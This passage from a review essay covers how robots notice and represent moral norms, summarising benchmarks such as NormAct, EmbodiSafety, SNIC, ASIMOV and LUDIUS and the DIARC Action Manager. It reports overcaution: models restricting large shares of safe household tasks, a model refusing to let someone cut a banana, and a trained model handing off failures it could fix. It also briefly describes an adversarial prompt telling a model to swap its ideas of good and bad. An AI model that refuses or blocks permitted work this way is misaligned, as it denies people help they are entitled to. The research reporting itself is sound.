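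Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl objected that the moral words were related in meaning, while the comparison words were not. Reading one word makes related words easier to recognise, which psychologists call semantic priming. Using the same method, Firestone and Scholl also found pop-out for words about fashion, such as "pajamas". If they are right, the effect comes from memory and is not specific to morality. The objection is part of a larger argument that what people think and want does not change what they see. Firestone (2019), in *Précis of “Cognition does not affect perception”*, points to visual illusions, which people continue to see even when they know they are illusions.

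Gantman and Van Bavel replied that a notion of perception that leaves out attention and expectation held little interest for them. This argument concerns where perception ends and does not by itself explain the fashion words. Gantman, Devraj-Kizuk and colleagues later replicated the original result while recording brain activity (*The time-course of moral perception*, 2020). Replication alone cannot settle the dispute, because both sides expect people to do better on the moral words. People may also differ greatly. In *Individual differences in the early recognition of moral information in lexical processing*, only participants more sensitive to harm and care showed an early brain response to moral words.

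If moral content really has priority, roboticists have a reason to build an early filter for it. If priming explains the effect, people notice more of whatever they have recently had in mind. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* uses priming to explain why the order in which people read moral dilemmas changes their answers, since the first dilemma makes some features of the second more salient. A robot might likewise notice more if it were reminded beforehand what kind of norm to look for.

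Human noticing is a flawed model for robots, however. According to *Was Blind But Now I See*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, people who feel threatened tend to fall back on rigid framings of a situation, which can make them miss ethically relevant information.

### Planners that reach the goal and miss the norm

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether robot planners pick up norms that nobody has mentioned. It uses 550 simulated scenes, fifty for each of eleven everyday tasks. In one task, a visitor helps a friend look for a ball, which is in someone else's bedroom with the door open. In others, the planner has to cross a road, collect a toy from a pickup point where people are queuing, or wash its hands. The planner can reach every goal by respecting the relevant norm or by breaking it. The instructions don't mention the norm, but the evidence that it applies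 is visible in the scene.

The planner receives a first-person image and a copy with the objects numbered, and replies with a sequence of actions from a fixed list. Zhao and colleagues scored only the actions, so a planner failed if it wrote about politeness and then jumped the queue.

Three general-purpose models served as planners: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. Without any hint, they reached the goal in 67.4 percent of 1,650 trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 percent, and they did both in 20.3 percent. Most commonly, in 779 trials, they reached the goal but broke the norm. A reminder of the general category of norm, such as "Please follow traffic rules", raised compliance to 43.9 percent, and stating the specific rule raised it to 63.8 percent. The effect was largest for norms the planners had almost entirely ignored. They stayed out of private bedrooms in 0.7 percent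 of trials without a hint and in 71.3 percent when given the rule. Since the scene and the goal stayed the same, the planners were often able to comply but did not detect that the norm applied.

Zhao and colleagues also used a classifier to sort the failures by cause. Planners failed to identify the relevant norm in 47.3 percent of all trials without a hint, and in 12.5 percent when given the specific rule. Failures in which they gave up the goal for the norm, or the norm for the goal, rose from 6.8 to 21.9 percent. As the planners got better at noticing the norm, more of their failures came at the next stage, fitting the norm and the goal together.

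The researchers then tried other kinds of hint on Gemini 3 Pro alone:

| What the prompt added | Goal reached (%) | Norm followed (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| The general category of norm | 78.9 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| The specific rule | 74.9 | 70.4 | 59.6 |
| A description of relevant facts in the scene | 67.5 | 67.1 | 50.2 |
| Five norms retrieved from a database | 83.6 | 24.5 | 23.1 |
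| A hint from a small trained model | 74.2 | 50.2 | 46.0 |

The norms retrieved from NormBank, a collection of more than 150,000 norms for particular situations, hardly helped. Descriptions of the scene that left out the rule helped almost as much as the rule itself. Zhao and colleagues conclude that planners have more trouble identifying the relevant evidence than getting access to general norms. The frame problem helps explain why. The search program built its query from the instruction, the visible objects and the location, and many norms could apply to a kitchen with bread and a plate in it. To find the right one, the program would first have to identify what matters about the scene.

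People wrote the descriptions, by contrast, and included only the facts that bore on the norm, for example that the food would dirty the plate and that there was a sink nearby. The description for the bedroom task comes close to stating the norm, since it includes the instruction to "consider whether you should enter although the bedroom door is open". The experiment therefore cannot show whether the planners had failed to perceive these facts or had perceived them without recognizing that they mattered. Giving the planners a description of everything in the scene, relevant or not, would help to separate the two explanations. If compliance still rose, the problem would be mainly one of perception. Poor retrieval may also account for part of the gap, because nobody checked whether the five norms were relevant.

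NormPredictor, the small trained model in the last row of the table, is a possible remedy. It takes the image and the goal and generates a short hint for the planner about the evidence and the norm. It identified the right norm in 67.3 percent of the scenes. When the researchers removed the image from its input, the share of trials in which the planner satisfied both goal and norm fell from 46.0 to 15.8 percent, so the hints depended on the scene and not just on the goal. A care robot could have a similar component that only detects moral relevance while the planner handles tasks such as making breakfast.

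NormAct is better evidence about etiquette than about serious moral matters. A planner that eats the bread without washing the plate is counted as violating a norm, though many people would wash it later and wrong nobody. Some of the failures had little to do with noticing. When crossing the road, the planners complied in 37.3 percent of trials without a hint and in 38.7 percent when the prompt told them to use the crosswalk. Every scene also has a solution that satisfies both the goal and the norm, so the benchmark does not test whether a planner would recognise a dilemma.

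### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

Language models can look much better at noticing what is morally relevant when somebody has already picked out the facts. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people in two experiments. The first used twelve short moral scenarios from published research. The models and a group of lay people had to list the morally relevant features of each scenario, weight them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what further information they would want. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs without knowing which came from a model. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks, and four of the six did better at identifying the relevant features.

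For the second experiment, the researchers wrote twelve new scenarios, removed morally loaded language and embedded the relevant features among irrelevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's V3 now did significantly worse than lay people at identifying the relevant features, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well. Professional philosophers did no better than anyone else.

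The reversal is real but modest. The scores from Kilov and colleagues' statistical model imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the weakest at identifying relevant features, would still have beaten the human answer in about 41 percent of comparisons. The human answers were also unusually good, because the researchers chose the best response to each scenario. The second experiment also changed several things at once. Its scenarios were noisier than the published ones, and they were new, so they could not have been in the models' training data. Either difference might explain the drop.

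All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones are probably better at this with written cases. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* offers some support for this, finding that frontier models' rubrics captured most of the considerations in human-written ones. But the planners in NormAct, which were models from late 2025 and 2026, still missed most of the norms when they had to act on an image and nobody had raised the subject.

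Danger can be harder to recognize in images and video than in text. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark that draws on injury reports from American hospitals. One report concerns a three-year-old with a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The benchmark has 319 such scenarios in text and 287 short generated videos. Of the videos, 94 show a realistic risk of injury. The others do not, though some might look risky. In text, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely kind of injury 92.3 percent of the time on average. In video, accuracy was 27 percent lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 percent lower for GPT-5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had a smaller drop.

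In a video of a child with a pill in his mouth, the model has to find the pill among everything else in the room, whereas a written description already mentions it. Even the video test is easier than a robot's situation, because the text question asks which injury is most likely and so reveals that there is a danger. Knowing about a danger also does not guarantee knowing what to do about it. When Jindal and colleagues asked the models whether a proposed action would remove, reduce, increase or not change the risk, the best score was 74 percent.

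### False alarms

A robot that treated every situation as morally charged wouldn't miss any that were, but it could wrongly distrust its users. Briggs imagines designers who, after a trickster repeatedly deceives their robot, build one that stops believing its operator as soon as it hears an unethical command. The trickster gives up, but ordinary users complain. One had forgotten which tower was which and couldn't explain the mistake because the robot had stopped listening.

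*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error in models from as late as autumn 2026. Its benchmark has 1,092 single-image tasks and 540 image-sequence tasks. For a single image, the model must choose whether to proceed, refuse, ask for clarification or proceed with precautions. For a sequence, it can also try to recover from a failure or hand over to a person. It must then explain the risk and give a suitable next step. The best of the sixteen existing models, Claude Opus 5.5, got everything right in 56.1 percent of the single-image tasks and 61.5 percent of the sequences.

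The leading models mostly erred by raising false alarms. On single-image tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly went ahead in only 4.6 percent of cases that called for refusal, clarification or precautions, but it put some restriction on 49.2 percent of safe tasks. Across both parts of the benchmark, the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google restricted between 26.3 and 75.4 percent of safe tasks. Several small models were too permissive instead. On single-image tasks, MiMo-Embodied-7B, which Xiaomi built for robots, restricted only 1.5 percent of the safe ones but went ahead with 66.1 percent of those that needed an intervention.

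Some of these false alarms are mild, since a model that adds an unnecessary precaution is counted as restricting the task, just like one that refuses. Judging from the percentages, the sequences also seem to include only 57 safe tasks, so those rates are rough. But the pattern is clear enough to need explaining, because the planners in NormAct erred heavily the other way. The prompts probably account for much of the difference. A model that has to choose between proceeding, refusing and taking precautions can infer that something may be wrong, whereas a NormAct planner is just asked to find a ball. The subject matter differs too, since EmbodiSafety mostly concerns physical hazards and harmful requests, and NormAct concerns manners and other people's property. On this evidence, the models have no stable sense of when a situation is morally charged, and a designer could push them towards either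 error by rewording the prompt.

Training can also shift the balance. Cui and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 40,000 examples. On single images, the share of tasks in which it wrongly went ahead fell from 64.7 to 7.0 percent, while the share of safe tasks it restricted rose from 1.9 to 17.4 percent. That is a good trade, and it shows that a model can wrongly go ahead on few tasks without restricting half of the safe ones, at least when the tasks resemble its training. The results on sequences were worse. The trained model never wrongly went ahead, but it restricted 71.9 percent of the safe tasks. It also handed a person 55.6 percent of the failures it could have fixed itself, up from 7.1 percent before training.

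False alarms matter more in a home than in a benchmark because most household tasks are harmless. Suppose a robot performs 1,000 tasks, 20 of which need an intervention, and errs at the same rates as Claude Opus 5.5 on the sequences. It would miss about one of the 20 and raise over 400 alarms about harmless tasks, so fewer than one alarm in twenty would be genuine. Ordinary chores would probably set off fewer false alarms than tasks designed to be tricky, but even a tenth as many would outnumber the genuine ones. A supervisor would soon stop taking the alarms seriously, and the robot would lose time on each one, which can be dangerous. Such frequent alarms also wouldn't help the robot with the frame problem, since it would still have to work out what, if anything, was wrong.

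How readily a robot should stop to think about a situation depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose *p* is the probability that the situation needs moral attention, *M* is how bad it would be to miss it, and *F* is how bad a false alarm would be. The robot should then stop and think when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is fifty times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 2 percent. Designers could set a lower threshold for anything involving medicine than for dusting, but they would have to decide in advance where moral problems are likely, and in an open world these can also arise while the robot is dusting.

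Designers can also make each false alarm less of a burden. In a dialogue that Briggs sketches, the operator tells the robot to go straight, and the robot answers that this would knock down the red tower. The operator had not thought of that and apologises. The robot does not have to decide whether the operator was malicious or careless, and if its objection had been unfounded, the operator could have dismissed it in one sentence. The care robot could check with its patient in the same way before most tasks, but not with a supervisor it cannot reach.

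## Representing norms so that a robot can use them

Once a robot detects a morally relevant fact, it has to connect the fact to a norm. The care robot may register that its patient is in pain and that nobody has approved a painkiller, but these facts won't affect what it does unless its software contains "relieve pain" and "ask before you medicate" in a usable form. Scheutz's third question is how designers should define such representations and how robots should use them.

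### What a representation has to capture

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) refines the idea of a norm as a shared expectation. Enough people in the community must follow the norm and also demand that others follow it. Many people put milk in their coffee, but they don't demand it of one another, so it is only a common preference. Queuing to order the coffee is a norm because people do it and expect one another to do it, and they demand it of anyone who doesn't.

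A robot therefore needs to store the action, context and type of each norm. The type matters for planning because prescriptions create goals, prohibitions stop the robot from pursuing a goal in certain ways, and permissions confirm goals it already has. The robot also needs an estimate of how many people comply with the norm and how strongly people demand compliance. The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep demanding compliance with a norm that fewer and fewer of them follow.

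People distinguish many degrees of norm strength. In four studies reported in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, Malle found that people consistently rank expressions such as "frowned upon", "unacceptable" and "forbidden". A robot that stored only "forbidden" would treat humming at night as being as serious as giving an unapproved drug.

The link between norms and contexts has the most experimental support. In *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017) showed 100 people pictures of everyday scenes such as a library, a beach and a jogging path, and gave them a minute per picture to type what one is allowed, not allowed or supposed to do there. For the library, 84 percent of those asked about permitted actions mentioned reading and 68 percent mentioned studying. Of the seven most frequent permitted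 actions for each of eight scenes, 56 in all, only five appeared in more than one scene. Prescriptions were even more specific, and *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, by Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, reports that 95 percent of the most frequent ones each appeared in only one scene.

In a second experiment, 360 people judged a list of actions for each picture. Half the actions came from the answers for that scene and half from the answers for other scenes. Participants accepted 97 percent of the permitted actions from the same scene, taking about 1.1 seconds each, but only 66 percent of those from other scenes. A picture alone seems to be enough to bring the right norms to mind.

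Prohibitions appear to be less specific to context than prescriptions. *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) reports that 87.5 percent of the ten most frequent prescriptions for each scene were unique to it, compared with 48.8 percent of the prohibitions. People also listed fewer prohibitions and agreed less about them. The paper suggests that a context directly brings to mind what one should do there, whereas people think of a prohibition only when they consider the forbidden action. People at a beach, for example, may think about whether nudity is allowed, but they don't need to remind themselves that murder is forbidden.

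This explanation is plausible, and it reveals a weakness in the method. When people list what one may or should do in a library, they probably mention what is distinctive about libraries and leave out norms that hold everywhere. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how specific norms are to their setting. Few participants would think to type some of the norms that a care robot needs most, such as not hurting anyone.

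If the explanation is right, designers should have the robot retrieve prescriptions and prohibitions differently. It could look up prescriptions as soon as it recognises the context, and check prohibitions whenever its planner proposes an action. Malle and colleagues suggest relying mainly on prescriptions, because comparing every possible plan with every norm would take too much computation. If a goal did not match any prescription for the context, the robot would ask about it. This would not be enough for the care robot, because relieving pain is one of its duties and so would pass the check. The robot would still have to find out that the obvious way of relieving pain is forbidden.

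Recognising the context is itself hard, because it can depend on the room, the time of day, who is present and what role the robot has. Malle and colleagues describe an alternative in which single features activate norms directly, so that in any room, somebody else's phone activates the norm against touching it. Nobody knows which method people use. Psychologists also disagree about how people acquire and follow norms. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, list theories based on reinforcement learning, on reducing prediction errors, on shared intentions and on specialised adaptations. Designers can therefore learn from the experiments what a robot's norms should do, but not what format to store them in.

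### One norm in several formats

Designers can choose from several formats. The table shows how "ask before you medicate" might look in each. Any numbers in it are invented.

| Format | The norm |
|---|---|
| Deontic logic | F(give, unapproved) |
| Temporal logic | (not give) until approved |
| Graded norm | D(give, unapproved) = 0.05 |
| Uncertain norm | [0.9, 1] :: F(give, unapproved) |
| Plain language | "Do not give the patient any medication until the supervisor has approved it." |

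Deontic logic adds three operators to ordinary logic. O(A) means that the action A is obligatory, P(A) that it is permitted, and F(A) that it is forbidden. Logicians usually define two in terms of the third, so F(A) means O(not A), and P(A) means not F(A). The main advantage of this format is that a program can draw inferences from a set of norms, and even prove that an action breaks one.

Malle and colleagues propose making the context part of the operator, as in the table, so that the formula relates an action to a context. An ordinary conditional, such as "unapproved → F(give)", causes a problem because in classical logic a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. Once the supervisor has approved the drug, the statement "if the drug is unapproved, the robot must give it" is also true, which is absurd as a norm.

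Plain deontic logic has no degrees of strength. In its standard version, O(A) and O(not A) also contradict each other. If the painkiller is the only way to relieve the patient's pain, the care robot both ought to give it and ought not to. Its norms are then inconsistent, and a program using classical logic could derive any conclusion from them. Robots that may face dilemmas need a version that tolerates conflicts. The logic also cannot determine whether its symbols apply to a situation, such as whether a supervisor who mutters "I suppose so" has approved the drug. Designers usually write such rules by hand and can revise them by changing a line.

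The deontic formula also leaves out order, although the norm is about doing one thing before another. Linear temporal logic describes sequences of events with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The strong version of "until" requires that the approval eventually comes. The supervisor may refuse, so this norm needs the weak version, which lacks that requirement. The formula in the table still has a loophole, since a single approval would allow any number of later doses. A careful designer would require a new approval for each dose. If the formula for "relieve pain" requires only that relief always eventually follows pain, the robot can satisfy it by bringing the drug next week, so the designer also has to add a deadline.

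A temporal formula describes what happens but doesn't mark it as required. The robot's software has to treat it as a requirement by trying to make the formula true. Daniel Kasenberg and Scheutz built a system that does this and considers each norm's importance when norms conflict. They have also worked on learning temporal formulas from observed behaviour. A trained person can read and correct the formulas such a program learns.

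Norms can also be graded by strength. In the version that Malle and colleagues describe, D takes a value from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed). A value of 0.05 makes giving the unapproved drug almost completely prohibited, while humming at night might get 0.4. The value could come from how consistently people comply, how forcefully they tell others to comply, and how severely they react to violations. But a single number can be ambiguous, since 0.5 could mean that everyone considers an action optional, or that half the evidence indicates it is required and half indicates it is forbidden.

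Sarathy and colleagues represent uncertainty by attaching an interval to each norm. They use Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence that allows for ignorance. The lower end, called belief, is the share of the evidence that supports the norm. The upper end, called plausibility, is 1 minus the share that counts against it. If 60 percent of the evidence supports a norm, 10 percent counts against it and the rest does neither, the interval is [0.6, 0.9]. In their library example, the norm against yelling has the interval [0.9, 1], and the norm against talking has [0.3, 0.6].

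The robot updates the interval after each piece of evidence *d*:

new belief = *p*₁ × old belief + *p*₂ × belief given *d*

Plausibility changes in the same way, and the weights *p*₁ and *p*₂ add up to 1. Suppose *p*₂ is 0.1 and the robot starts with no evidence, so its interval is [0, 1]. One person says that the norm holds, which gives [0.1, 1]. A second says that it doesn't, which gives [0.09, 0.9]. Each definite answer shrinks the interval by a tenth, whether it is yes or no, so after 30 answers the width is about 0.04. The interval's width reflects how much evidence the robot has, and its position reflects how far people agree. Because the newest answer always has a weight of 0.1, the robot can track changing norms, but a few unreliable witnesses in a row could mislead it.

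Sarathy and colleagues tested the method on 30 people's answers about six actions in a library and six on a jogging path. Four actions, including running, were the same in both places. In each context, the intervals converged on the proportion of people who had said yes. This is a modest success, since the program received direct answers about norms and essentially had to recover an average. The interval also measures something different from a norm's strength. Everyone may agree on a trivial rule of table manners, while only nurses know a vital rule about drugs. A robot would need both the interval and the graded value.

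Plain language can express almost anything the other formats can, along with reasons and exceptions, and people can check it without learning logic. Until recently, robots could not use it. When someone asked roboticists in 2009 about building in Asimov's laws, they answered that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Now a designer can put a rule in the prompt of the language model that plans the robot's actions, and revise it by editing the sentence. But the rule's effect then depends on how the model interprets it, and nobody can prove that the robot will follow it.

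### Why robots have to learn norms

The experiments with pictures help explain why Malle and Scheutz think designers cannot program every norm in advance. If nearly every context has its own prescriptions, the number of norms grows almost as fast as the number of contexts. Malle and colleagues chose their scenes from a list of 40 common settings, and ten prescriptions for each would make about 400. A team could write 400, but a waiter and a customer have different norms in the same restaurant, each household adds its own, and norms change after the robot has left the factory. In an open world, the robot will also enter contexts that no one has listed.

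People learn norms from four kinds of evidence, according to Malle and colleagues, and each has gaps that would affect a robot too:

- **Instruction** is the most direct, but people seldom state norms, and when they do, they leave out much of the context. A robot that has learned "if C, do A" still has to recognise C.
- **Behaviour** shows what people commonly do. It reveals little about prohibitions, because someone who obeys a prohibition usually does nothing that an observer could see. A robot could watch nurses for a month without seeing that they never give unapproved drugs.
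- **Consequences** help to separate norms from desires. Waiting in line for ice cream costs people time and benefits others, which suggests a norm. Eating the ice cream doesn't.
- **Approval and disapproval** reveal a norm and something of its strength. But people rarely praise others for doing what is normal, and the robot learns from disapproval only after somebody has broken the norm.

Any program that learns norms from behaviour must distinguish them from desires. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, so counting how many people do each is not enough to identify the norm. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) proposes that people solve this by treating norms as influences that everyone in a context shares, and desires as differing from person to person. A program could do the same by checking whether one shared rule explains the behaviour better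 than many separate desires.

Standard machine-learning methods do not make this distinction. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes behaviour and infers which rewards would explain it. A program that watched a classroom might conclude that the teacher is breaking the norms that the students follow. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. No hospital would let a robot learn this way which drugs it may give. Malle and colleagues add that neither method produces a representation of a norm. The robot learns which action is best in a situation, but not whether this is because of a norm, a habit or convenience, so it can't recognise that two norms conflict or explain its choice.

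Malle and colleagues recommend a hybrid approach. Designers give the robot an initial set of legal, moral and social norms for its role, and the robot adds to them and updates them by observing people, taking instruction and asking for advice. They acknowledge that some of its teachers will be bad, citing Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages in 2016, but they trust the community to make up for such people, as it does when children learn norms.

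That trust is reasonable for table manners but risky for medicine. A patient in pain will strongly disapprove when the robot refuses to bring a painkiller, and a robot that learned from disapproval might conclude that the rule about permission is weak. So the initial set should also specify who may change each norm. The household could decide whether guests take off their shoes, but only the supervisor could change the rule about drugs.

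### Giving language models the rules

Language models have already absorbed a great deal about norms from text, which might make an explicit list unnecessary. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, tested this idea with SNIC (Situated Norms in Context), a set of 9,000 written scenes. In each scene, someone makes an ambiguous request, and the model has to use a norm to identify the object they mean. For example, a person who asks for a mug probably means the clean one if they are serving drinks, but a dirty one if they are washing up. The scenes cover seven norms and two conflicts between norms.

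The twelve models picked the expected object about 44 percent of the time on average when given only the scene. Adding a formal description of the scene in the logic-programming language Prolog barely changed the average. When the prompt also listed the norms, the average rose to 70.5 percent. GPT-4.1 scored 57.0 percent with the scene alone, 59.6 percent with the formal description added, and 99.6 percent with the norms as well. The smallest Llama model fell from 33.7 to 12.0 percent with the formal description, and adding the norms raised it only to 26.6 percent.

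Stronger models than these were available in 2026. Ten of the twelve were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and all dated from 2024 or 2025. The scores also depend on expected answers that are themselves uncertain. Abrams and colleagues wrote 120 scenes, asked 210 people what the speaker meant, and kept the 51 in which the expected object received the most votes or tied for the most. They then generated the 9,000 scenes from these 51 by varying details such as the objects, without asking people again. Even in the 51 scenes, only about half of the responses named the expected object alone, and another third named it together with others. In five of the nine categories, agreement between participants was no better than chance.

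A model that picked a different object may therefore have made a reasonable choice. The list of norms showed the models which interpretation the researchers had in mind, as well as how to behave. SNIC is good evidence that a capable model can apply a short list of rules, but weaker evidence that models haven't learned the norms. The list was also short and always included the right norm, whereas the planners in NormAct hardly benefited when Zhao and colleagues retrieved five norms per scene from a large database.

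In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used AI models to write what they call a robot constitution, a set of plain-language rules that goes into a model's prompt. They started with photographs of homes and offices taken by robots and people doing everyday tasks. A model proposed a dangerous change to each photograph, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator made the change. The first model then wrote instructions that a robot might receive in the scene, some of them undesirable, and rules to prevent the bad outcomes. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

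Other programs merged thousands of these rules into shorter sets and amended them. To amend a rule, a model generated a situation in which following it would be wrong, rewrote the rule to cover that situation, and repeated the process. Asimov's first law, for example, might stop a robot surgeon from making a cut that would save the patient's life, so the amended version required the robot to minimise harm.

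The researchers compared constitutions on the first version of ASIMOV, the benchmark that Jindal and colleagues later extended. Gemini 1.5 Pro classified instructions as undesirable or not, and the researchers defined alignment as the share of its judgments that matched human ones. With the best constitution, alignment averaged 84.3 percent across two conditions. In the normal condition, it was 87.7 percent with this constitution and 83.6 percent with none. In the adversarial condition, the researchers prompted the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey its constitution. Alignment was then 80.9 percent with the constitution and 33.6 percent without it.

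So the rules added little to the model's own judgment, but they preserved most of its performance when that judgment was compromised. The comparison somewhat favours the constitutions because the model without one answered a different question, whether the instruction was undesirable, and had no rules to consult. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also an old model now. Still, it makes sense that specific rules help in the adversarial condition, because "do not leave the fenced area" is harder for a malicious reader to reinterpret than "do what a good person would do".

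Longer constitutions tended to do better, but the best one was as long as a short book, with 128 rules and about 298,000 characters. A constitution with 32 rules and 12,545 characters scored 82.3 percent. Amending a constitution did not always help. Asimov's three laws scored 75.1 percent as written and 67.7 percent after ten rounds of amendments. In a live demonstration, a model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution included a rule to be careful with fragile items.

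A model that already knows the usual custom might follow it instead of a stated rule. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests for this directly with a benchmark in which a model controls a simulated household robot for six separate weeks, with 750 scored episodes. One week follows a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, under house rules that the robot receives in advance. In every household, the robot has to do what people ask while keeping to the rules, and refusing does not count as success. For example, one rule bans speakers after ten at night but allows the television with captions. When a resident asks for the news at 11:10, the robot should turn it on with captions and no sound.

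For eleven episodes of the Seollal week, the researchers reversed the rules, so that the robot had to serve children before elders, or hand an elder something with one hand instead of two. The seven models tested had 57 passes between them under the original rules, and in 56 of those cases the model also passed under the reversed rules. The only failure came from a Gemini model that used up its allowance of calls by repeatedly searching its memory. This is strong evidence that recent models can follow a stated rule even when it contradicts custom. But the rules were about manners, and the count leaves out cases where the model had failed under the original rules. It is harder to say whether a model would, or should, follow a reversed rule that seemed harmful.

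### Explicit rules and knowledge in the weights

A norm can be stated explicitly or left in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Explicit rules are easier to inspect. A supervisor can read "do not give medication until I have approved it" and object to the wording, but nobody can simply read a norm off billions of weights. This advantage shrinks as the rules multiply, since few people would check a constitution of 298,000 characters. Reading a rule also doesn't reveal how a model will interpret it, as the banana example showed. Logical formulas avoid that problem in the reasoning, but not in the perception that determines whether "approved" is true.

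Explicit rules are also much easier to revise. The models in LUDIUS changed their behaviour as soon as the text changed. To change a model's behaviour through its weights, Kim and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on about 504,000 examples of robot decisions. Its success rate rose from 35 to 54 percent in the Seollal week and from 30 to 47 percent in the week about safety. But in the safety week, the share of episodes in which the model aimed at an appropriate response fell from 60 to 55 percent. The training had made the robot better at carrying out its decisions but apparently a little worse at making them when safety was at stake. Editing a rule can have side effects too, but people can see what they changed.

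A model's weights cover more norms than a written list of rules. Without being given any rules, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged more than four in five instructions as people did, which a list of a few lines could not have achieved by itself. Weights also hold norms that nobody thinks to write down, such as not using a stranger's toothbrush, though the planners in NormAct often failed to use such knowledge when nothing prompted them to.

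Designers of a care robot could sensibly leave most everyday conduct to the model's weights and state the norms that are specific to the household or too important to leave to interpretation. The rule about medication is too important to leave to interpretation, and designers could write it in logic as well as in plain language, so that an ordinary program can check the model's plan against it. But if they formalise only that rule, the program will do no more than the locked medicine drawer does. To recognise that the two norms conflict, the robot needs both in a form that the same part of its software can use.

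## Finding that an action, or every action, is impermissible

Once the care robot has its norms in a usable form, it can check its options against them, as Scheutz's second and fourth questions require. The robot can find that giving the drug is forbidden by examining that action alone, but to find that every action is forbidden, it needs a complete list of its options and must check each one.

### From a simple filter to an empty set

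Scheutz writes the successive fixes to a robot's decision-making as rules. The first gives a robot that would do A in situation S a list of impermissible actions, ImpAct:

in S, if A is not in ImpAct, do A

If the care robot's list contains "give an unapproved drug", this rule leaves the patient in pain. Once the designers have added "no action" to the list as well, the robot has to collect the actions that are still permissible and choose the best:

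PermAct(S) = {A : A is applicable in S and A is not in ImpAct}

in S, do the action in PermAct(S) with the highest utility

An action is "applicable" if the robot's decision software treats it as a candidate. If every applicable action, including inaction, is in ImpAct, the set of impermissible actions, then PermAct(S), the set of permissible ones, is empty and the rule selects nothing. The robot then stands still, even though inaction is also impermissible. A programmer can easily make the software check for an empty set, but the robot would still need a way to choose among impermissible actions.

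A robot can find every option impermissible only if inaction is sometimes forbidden, because otherwise it could always do nothing. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* makes a similar point about people. It argues that philosophers could settle whether moral dilemmas exist by deciding whether allowing something, as opposed to doing it, can ever be absolutely prohibited. Designers who forbid inaction have taken a side in that debate, perhaps without noticing. The prohibition also has to vary with the situation, or a care robot could never stand idle while its patient slept.

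### The DIARC Action Manager

Scheutz and Malle built a version of this filter into DIARC, the software architecture that Scheutz's laboratory uses for its robots. The component called the Action Manager carries out scripts, and it works as follows:

1. When a script starts, the Action Manager receives a set of impermissible actions, which can depend on the context.
2. It checks each action in the script against the set.
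3. If an action is in the set, it searches for a permissible alternative. This may include asking the task planner for a completely new plan.
4. If it finds no alternative, it consults a moral reasoner, if the robot has one, about whether to override the prohibition. An override might be warranted because not acting would be morally worse.
5. If the moral reasoner recommends an override, the Action Manager performs the action but leaves it in the forbidden set. Otherwise the script fails.

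Because the action stays in the set, each override is a single exception. A care robot that gives one unapproved dose this way does not gain permission to give another. The Action Manager also records where it searched for alternatives and considered an override. Scheutz, Malle and Briggs (2015), in *Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots*, present such a system as a first attempt that can detect "some" norm violations and use its records to justify its actions.

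When a script fails, the robot stops, but the Action Manager hasn't checked whether stopping is permissible because it checks only the actions in the script. Only the optional moral reasoner compares acting with not acting. Without it, the care robot would look for an alternative to the drug, find none and leave the patient in pain. DYALab's later *Context-Sensitive Planning* has the same gap. It combines DIARC with place recognition and a planner that takes norms into account, so that the robot can detect and refuse to carry out plans that violate norms, but refusing may also be wrong.

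*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design, for almost any kind of AI agent, that divides the work in a similar way. In GRACE, one module uses logic to work out which types of action are permissible. Another module, which could be a language model, picks the most useful action of those types, and a guard blocks any action that doesn't fit a permitted type.

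Jahn and colleagues' main example is an imaginary therapy assistant. A patient writes, "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." The only norm that applies protects private data, including the patient's location, so the assistant can't effectively prevent the harm and does nothing. A human adviser who sees this then adds a norm requiring the assistant to report foreseeable harm, and ranks it above privacy. The change will help later patients but may come too late for this one. The example serves to explain the design, and Jahn and colleagues have yet to evaluate the full system.

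### Forbidden states

People often find it easier to name an outcome than to list the actions that would lead to it. "Keep the patient hydrated" is shorter than a list of all the ways to let someone become dehydrated. Scheutz and Malle therefore also let the Action Manager receive a set of impermissible states and check a script's goals against that set.

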